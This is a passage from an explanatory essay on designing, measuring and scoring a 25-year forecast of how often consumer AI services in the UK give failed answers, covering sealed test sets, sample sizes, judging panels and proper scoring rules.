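The users in the example are adults in the UK. Even a group this simple can make a forecast hard to check. Muehlhauser describes a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. The researchers who checked it found two sources that disagreed, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over. But statisticians will probably still count people aged 18 and over in 2051.

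The requests are for information or advice. Errands such as booking a trip get a separate forecast, because their task mix could change completely.

"Mistakes" is the hardest word to replace. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what counted as regularly selling a dish, or even as a restaurant, and an arbiter had to settle it. Good Judgment's *Let Me Get This Strait* (2026) describes a worse case. The prediction market Polymarket let people bet on whether Iran would "severely restrict" shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. It didn't define the phrase as a fall of at least 80% in ship traffic until 1 March 2026, after air strikes had drawn attention to the question.

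In the example, an answer is a failure if a reasonable person who relied on it would be wrong about their question or worse off for acting on it. This includes answers that leave out something important. "I don't know" is a failure if two graders can find the answer in public sources within ten minutes. Without that rule, companies could lower the failure rate by making their AIs refuse to answer more often.

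Graders also record the severity of each failure. A failure is harmful if it would probably cost the user at least £100 in 2026 prices, endanger their health or make them lose a legal right. The forecaster attaches 200 graded answers from 2026, with the reason for each grade, because graders in 2051 will learn more from examples than from the word "reasonable".

The forecast can be checked if "far fewer" is replaced with a baseline and a threshold. Suppose that 5% of answers in December 2026 are failures. A threshold of 2% would work better than 1%, because the four scenarios described earlier all end at about 1.0% to 1.3%, so slightly stricter grading could decide the result at 1%. A 2% threshold still requires the failure rate to fall by more than half.

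The forecast can replace "in 25 years" with "in December 2051". A forecast that the rate will fall below 2% *by* 2051 would come true even if the rate did so only briefly in 2040. Measuring in the same month as the baseline also means that both samples include seasonal questions, such as those about Christmas presents.

### Judges and replacements

The forecaster may die before it is time to apply these rules, so someone else may have to do it. A good model is the bet that Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor made in 2002 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. In this test, judges exchange text messages with a computer and with people, and try to tell which is which. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) gives the bet's rules.

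Each man appoints one member of a three-person committee, and those two members choose the third. If either man is unavailable, the Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, appoints someone to represent his views. The two men, or the committee if either is unavailable, can change the rules only if the rules are inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's intent. Kurzweil and the committee can also call for trial tests before 2029 if they pay for them, which could reveal problems with the procedure while there's time to fix them.

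The example uses a similar panel. A consumer organisation, an AI industry association and a university statistics department each appoint one judge and name a successor. The judges can correct a rule that has become impossible to apply, but they can't change the threshold.

Data sources can disappear much sooner than 2051. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an expert check 100 forecasting questions that AI had written only a few months earlier. The expert judged that three had to be annulled (cancelled without a result) because data were unavailable. A US government shutdown had halted data collection for one, and the permitted sources for the other two didn't publish the figures. Historically, Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions.

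Metaculus normally replaces a defunct source with the closest working equivalent, unless the question's author has ruled that out. A 25-year forecast should list its replacements in order. If the organisation that runs the yearly measurement closes, the judges choose a successor or, if they can't find one, commission a single sample in 2051. If people make their requests to household robots instead of separate AI services, the forecast covers the robots. The judges annul the forecast only if hardly anyone makes such requests any more or nobody can collect a fair sample.

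The forecaster should also say how likely the forecast is to be annulled. If the measurement has a 1% chance each year of ending for good, it has a 78% chance (0.99²⁵) of lasting 25 years. At 2% a year, that chance falls to 60%.

### A sealed test and a fresh sample

The judges need the failure rate on a fixed, sealed test and the failure rate in use, measured on a fresh sample each year. Both must be graded by the same written rules.

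For the fixed test, researchers collect 15,000 real requests in December 2026 and work out what a good answer to each must contain. They can't reuse the same requests in every test, because a company receives every request sent to its product and could train on it. They therefore divide the requests at random into five sets of 3,000, which makes the sets about equally difficult. They use one set immediately and seal the others for 2028, 2031, 2036 and 2051.

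The researchers also publish a digital fingerprint of each sealed file, a short code that software calculates from the contents and that changes if anyone alters a single character. In 2051 anyone can recalculate it to check that the questions haven't changed. The fingerprint can't show whether someone has copied the questions, so each time the researchers open a part, they write several hundred new questions to the same specification. If the services do much better on the sealed questions than on the new ones, the sealed ones have probably leaked.

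Outdated answers are a bigger problem. A 2026 answer key would eventually list a dead pope as the current one, as several chatbots did in 2025. The researchers can favor requests whose answers will last, such as comparing two phone contracts that the user supplies. In 2051, people who haven't seen the services' answers remove the requests that no longer make sense, then remove requests of the same kinds from the 2026 results. Otherwise, the services might seem to have improved only because the remaining requests were easier.

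For the fresh sample, researchers choose 1,000 adults at random every December and copy three of each person's requests, also chosen at random. They ask what the person wanted, because a grader can't always tell from the request. This sample includes kinds of request that nobody imagined in 2026. Its main weakness is that people may refuse to take part, or hold back requests about their health or debts, where mistakes do the most harm.

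The two measurements are more informative together.

| Sealed test | Fresh sample | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate falls | Failure rate falls | The services are better, and users benefit |
| Failure rate falls | No change | People ask for harder things, or the sealed questions leaked |
| No change | Failure rate falls | People ask for easier things, or have given up on what fails |
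| No change | No change | Little has improved |

Graders change too, and an answer that satisfied people in 2026 may annoy them in 2051. Researchers can measure this change by keeping the 2026 answers and having graders in 2051 mark them mixed with new ones, without knowing which is which. Suppose the original graders failed 5% of the 2026 answers and the 2051 graders fail 8% of them. The standard has become stricter, so if the 2051 graders fail 3% of the new answers, that rate should be compared with 8%. The forecast has to specify in advance whose standard decides the result. The example forecast uses the 2026 standard, and graders qualify by marking the attached sample answers correctly.

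The human baseline uses the blind comparison with professionals described earlier, but professionals who work without AI may be hard to find by 2051. The Turing test bet deals with a similar problem by defining a human as a person whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, internally or externally. The example likewise compares the services with professionals who use reference works but no AI. If such professionals are rare by 2051, the comparison will be a weaker guide to what users could have got elsewhere.

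### How many requests?

No sample can prove that a failure rate is zero. If a service fails at a rate p, its chance of answering n independent requests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible with 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3 / n

Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes 3,000 requests with no failures, or about 4,700 with one. Even a service with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would get through 3,000 requests without a failure only 22% of the time.

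Detecting a change between two years takes a sample in each of them. For an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from p₁ to p₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each sample needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Fall in the failure rate | Requests needed in each sample |
|---|---|
| 5% to 2% | 590 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,300 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.2% to 0.1% | 23,500 |

Each row except the first shows a halving, but halvings are harder to detect when failures are rarer. A yearly sample of 3,000 would detect a fall from 2% to 1% but would probably miss one from 0.2% to 0.1%.

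Three requests from the same person are also less informative than three from different people, because someone who asks about tax once will probably do so again. If the correlation between one person's results is 0.1, the 3,000 requests give about as much information as 2,500 independent ones. Near the 2% threshold, the margin of error is about 0.5 percentage points either way. The example therefore uses 10,000 requests in the most important years, which reduces the margin to 0.3 points.

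A measured rate of 1.9% would still be too close to 2% to show statistically that the true rate was below it, but the forecast has to be resolved as "yes" or "no". The simplest rule is to use the measured rate and publish the margin of error beside it. Requiring proof that the true rate was below 2% would favour "no" whenever the evidence was limited. Metaculus warns against questions that put such a heavy burden of proof on one side.

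Grading is the largest cost. Bosse and colleagues' expert needed an average of 13 minutes to resolve each question, even with help from AI. At that rate, two graders each checking 3,000 answers would need 1,300 hours in total, which would cost £52,000 at £40 an hour. About £19,500 set aside in 2026 would pay for the last-resort sample in 2051 if it earned 4% a year above inflation and graders' wages rose no faster than prices.

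### Setting the probabilities

The forecaster can now estimate the failure rate in the fresh sample of 2051. A single probability for "below 2%" would not distinguish a rate of 1.9% from one of 0.01%, so the example divides the possible rates into four ranges.

The forecast can start from the four records of older technologies compared earlier. If a 5% failure rate changed for 25 years at the pace seen in each record, it would end between 0.5% and 2% in two cases, between 2% and 5% in one, and at 5% in the fourth.

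The forecaster then gives each scenario a weight and estimates the chance of each range under that scenario. These chances are more spread out than the single figures given earlier for the scenarios, because the floor is uncertain and people's requests will change.

| | Weight | Below 0.5% | 0.5% to 2% | 2% to 5% | 5% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling slows after 2030 | 30% | 15% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
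| Steady progress | 20% | 35% | 40% | 15% | 10% |
| AI takes over AI research | 30% | 55% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Long pause | 20% | 10% | 45% | 35% | 10% |
| All scenarios, weighted | | 30% | 38% | 22% | 10% |
| Older technologies | | 0% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Final forecast | | 20% | 42% | 23% | 15% |

The last row is a weighted average, with two-thirds of the weight on the scenarios and one-third on the older technologies. These weights are a judgement, and another forecaster might reasonably reverse them. The final forecast is a 62% chance that the rate will be below 2% and an 85% chance that it will be below today's 5%.

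These probabilities assume that the judges don't annul the forecast, as they might if consumer AI services disappeared. A forecaster who thinks these services are most likely to disappear if AI takes over AI research should give that scenario less weight here than in a general forecast about AI.

The forecaster should also check the weights by converting them to shorter periods. A 20% chance of a long pause within 25 years is equivalent to about a 4% chance in each five-year period. Someone who finds that too low should raise the 20%.

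### Conditional forecasts and checkpoints

If governments impose a long pause, readers in 2051 will want to know what the forecaster predicted for that case. In the same table, the chance of a rate below 2% is 53% with a long pause and 64% without one. Metaculus handles pairs of conditional forecasts like this automatically. Once it's clear whether the condition occurred, the platform annuls the forecast for the case that didn't happen and later scores the other.

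The difference of 11 points isn't an estimate of what a pause would do. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain that a forecaster may expect more COVID-19 deaths if a government requires masks, even if masks save lives, because governments are more likely to require them when many people are dying. Governments might likewise pause AI because it was failing badly. To estimate the effect of a pause, the forecaster would have to say what would happen if one started immediately and everything else stayed the same.

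Checkpoints after 2, 5 and 10 years give people some evidence about the forecast before 2051. The table compares two paths for a failure rate that starts at 5%. In one, the rate halves every 19 years, just fast enough to reach 2% by 2051. The other is the steady-progress scenario described earlier.

| December | Halving every 19 years | Steady progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| 2031 | 4.2% | 1.7% |
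| 2036 | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| 2051 | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The 2028 checkpoint can distinguish fast progress from slow, but not slow progress from none, because a fall of 0.4 points is smaller than the margin of error even with 10,000 requests in each sample. By 2031 slow progress should be distinguishable from no change as well. The first checkpoint also lets the graders and judges rehearse while the people who wrote the rules can still explain what they meant.

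The forecaster can publish new probabilities at each checkpoint but must leave the originals in place. Otherwise, nobody in 2051 will be able to tell what the forecaster believed in 2026.

### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives the formula for a set of N forecasts:

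Brier score = (1/N) × the sum of (forecast − outcome)²

A lower score is better. If the rate in 2051 is below 2%, the 62% forecast scores (0.62 − 1)², or 0.14. If it isn't, the forecast scores 0.62², or 0.38. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. If the rate turns out to be 1.4%, the forecast scores ln 0.42, or −0.87, because it gave 42% to the range containing that rate. Giving each of the four ranges 25% would have scored −1.39. The logarithmic score heavily penalizes false certainty. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* points out that going from 99% to 99.9% gains only 0.009 if the event happens but loses 2.3 if it doesn't.

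Both scores are "proper", which means forecasters get their best average score by stating what they believe. Someone who believes 62% and says 62% expects a Brier score of 0.24. Saying 90% to sound more impressive worsens the expected score to 0.31.

That holds only on average, so a single forecast is little evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose the true chance that the rate falls below 2% is 62%, and a rival forecasts 95%. The rival has a 62% chance of scoring better than someone who forecasts 62%, despite being badly overconfident. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* warns that ranking people by their best results would reward this kind of overconfidence.

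Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes about 100 different questions to distinguish skill from luck. Small errors take more questions to detect. If events that a forecaster rated at 60% happen 70% of the time, it would take about 180 independent events to have a good chance of noticing.

A set of related forecasts helps less than its size suggests, because one surprise, such as a breakthrough in training, could make many of them right or wrong together. By the formula used earlier for voting models, 20 forecasts whose results have an average correlation of 0.3 provide only about as much evidence as three independent ones. A better set covers different subjects, such as prices, refusals, errands and human performance.

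Related forecasts can also help explain why a forecaster was wrong. If results improved as expected on the sealed test but not on the fresh sample, the forecaster was probably right about the technology but wrong about what people would use it for.

### Keeping the forecast for 25 years

As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known old forecasting studies ever went back to check them. A forecaster can make it less likely that a forecast goes unchecked by leaving copies of the text with several libraries and web archives, and by funding named organisations to check it. The sealed questions need separate storage. Two institutions could each hold an encrypted copy while a third holds the keys.

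The Long Now Foundation runs Long Bets, a public register of predictions. Under *The Rules of Long Bets*, the foundation publishes a prediction for $50 and keeps it available permanently. Anyone can challenge the prediction, and if the two sides agree, each stakes at least $200 for charity. The foundation decides who won if the bettors disagree or are no longer alive. Its *Long Bets 02013 Update* (2013) lists bets it had already judged, on subjects such as Russia's software industry and American driving.

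Long Bets works better as an archive than as an incentive. Odds are always even, so a bet can't show whether the bettor is 62% or 90% confident. The foundation also keeps half of the investment growth. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* assumes that a stake grows by 3% a year there, compared with 7% in the stock market. At those rates, $1,000 staked on a certain win would bring the winner's charity about $4,200 after 25 years, while $1,000 invested in shares would bring it $5,400. Beyond about 18 years, investing in shares would bring the charity more than even a certain win. The same analysis found that more than three times as many expired predictions were false as true, although the people who made them presumably thought them more likely than not.

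Metaculus lets people state any probability and revise it as often as they like. One of its long-dated questions, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), is about the Kurzweil and Kapor bet. By September 2025, 524 people had made forecasts, and the combined probability that an AI would pass was 85%. The platform averages scores over a question's life, so a forecast that stands for the first five years of a 25-year question counts for a fifth of the total. It usually rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, so it could host this forecast only if another organisation did the measuring and published one clear result.

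A score that arrives in 2051 gives forecasters little reason to work hard in 2026. To reward them sooner, *Save 2050* (2026) proposes regular interim scoring, modelled on futures exchanges, where traders settle gains and losses as prices change rather than only when the contract ends. The forecast's checkpoints could provide these interim scores, though a forecaster could do well at all of them and still be wrong about 2051.

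Karger and colleagues' method, reciprocal scoring, rewards people for predicting what other good forecasters will say. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, for the end of that month. One group could win prizes for accuracy, a second for matching a panel of proven forecasters, and a third only by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. On another measure, which included how uncertain people said they were, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

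All the questions resolved within a month, so the experiment provides little evidence about forecasts for 2051. The method can also reward a shared mistake, because a forecaster who expects the panel to be wrong scores better by agreeing with it. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend using the method to supplement ordinary accuracy scores.

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that can pay forecasters without anyone observing the outcome. People forecast one after another, each seeing all the earlier forecasts, and the market may close at random after each forecast. When it closes, it pays all but the last few people according to how well they anticipated the final forecast, and pays the last few a flat fee. The final forecast is used in place of the outcome because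 the final forecaster has seen the most information.

Honesty is provably an equilibrium under these methods, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that forecasters are fully rational, start from the same beliefs and hold separate pieces of evidence. The last assumption is doubtful for AI, where many forecasters study the same few charts, so a market of this kind could promptly pay people for agreeing on a wrong forecast. The safest approach would be to use these methods for small early rewards and keep the largest prize for the result in 2051.

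### The finished forecast

*Made on 5 December 2026. All rates and probabilities are illustrative.*

1. In December 2051, fewer than 2% of the answers that consumer AI services give to adults in the UK will be failures. Probability: 62%.

2. The services are the five that UK adults use most, weighted by use, among those that answer ordinary-language requests with software and cost no more than £20 a month in December 2026 prices. The forecast covers requests for information or advice, in any language.

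3. An answer is a failure if a reasonable person who relied on it would be wrong about what they had asked, or worse off for acting on it. "I don't know" is a failure if two graders can find the answer in public sources within ten minutes. Graders follow the 200 attached examples and record harmful failures separately.

4. The baseline is 5%, from 10,000 requests in December 2026. Researchers use the same method to collect 10,000 requests in December 2028, 2031, 2036 and 2051, and 3,000 in every other December. The measured rate decides the result, and the researchers publish its margin of error.

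5. The probabilities for the 2051 rate are 20% for below 0.5%, 42% for 0.5% to under 2%, 23% for 2% to under 5%, and 15% for 5% or more.

6. The probability of a rate below 2% is 53% if, for at least three consecutive years before December 2051, both the United States and China ban the training of AI models above a stated limit on computing power. Otherwise it is 64%.

7. At the checkpoints, the probabilities are 50% for a rate below 4% in 2028, 55% for below 3% in 2031, and 45% for below 2% in 2036.

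8. Three related forecasts use the same rules. The failure rate on the part of the sealed 2026 test opened in 2051 will be below 2% (90%). The rate of harmful failures in the fresh sample will be less than a quarter of its 2026 level (55%). On 600 of the 2051 requests, professionals working without AI will fail more often than the services do (85%).

9. A consumer organisation, an AI industry association and a university statistics department each appoint one judge and name a successor. Two votes decide. The judges may correct a rule that nobody can apply any longer, but they may not change a threshold or a date.

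10. If the measuring organisation closes, the judges choose another. If they can't, they use the money set aside to commission one sample of 3,000 requests in December 2051. If people then put such requests mainly to another kind of software or machine, the forecast covers that instead. If hardly anyone makes such requests, or nobody can collect a fair sample, the judges annul the forecast. Probability of annulment: 22%. All the other probabilities assume that this doesn't happen.
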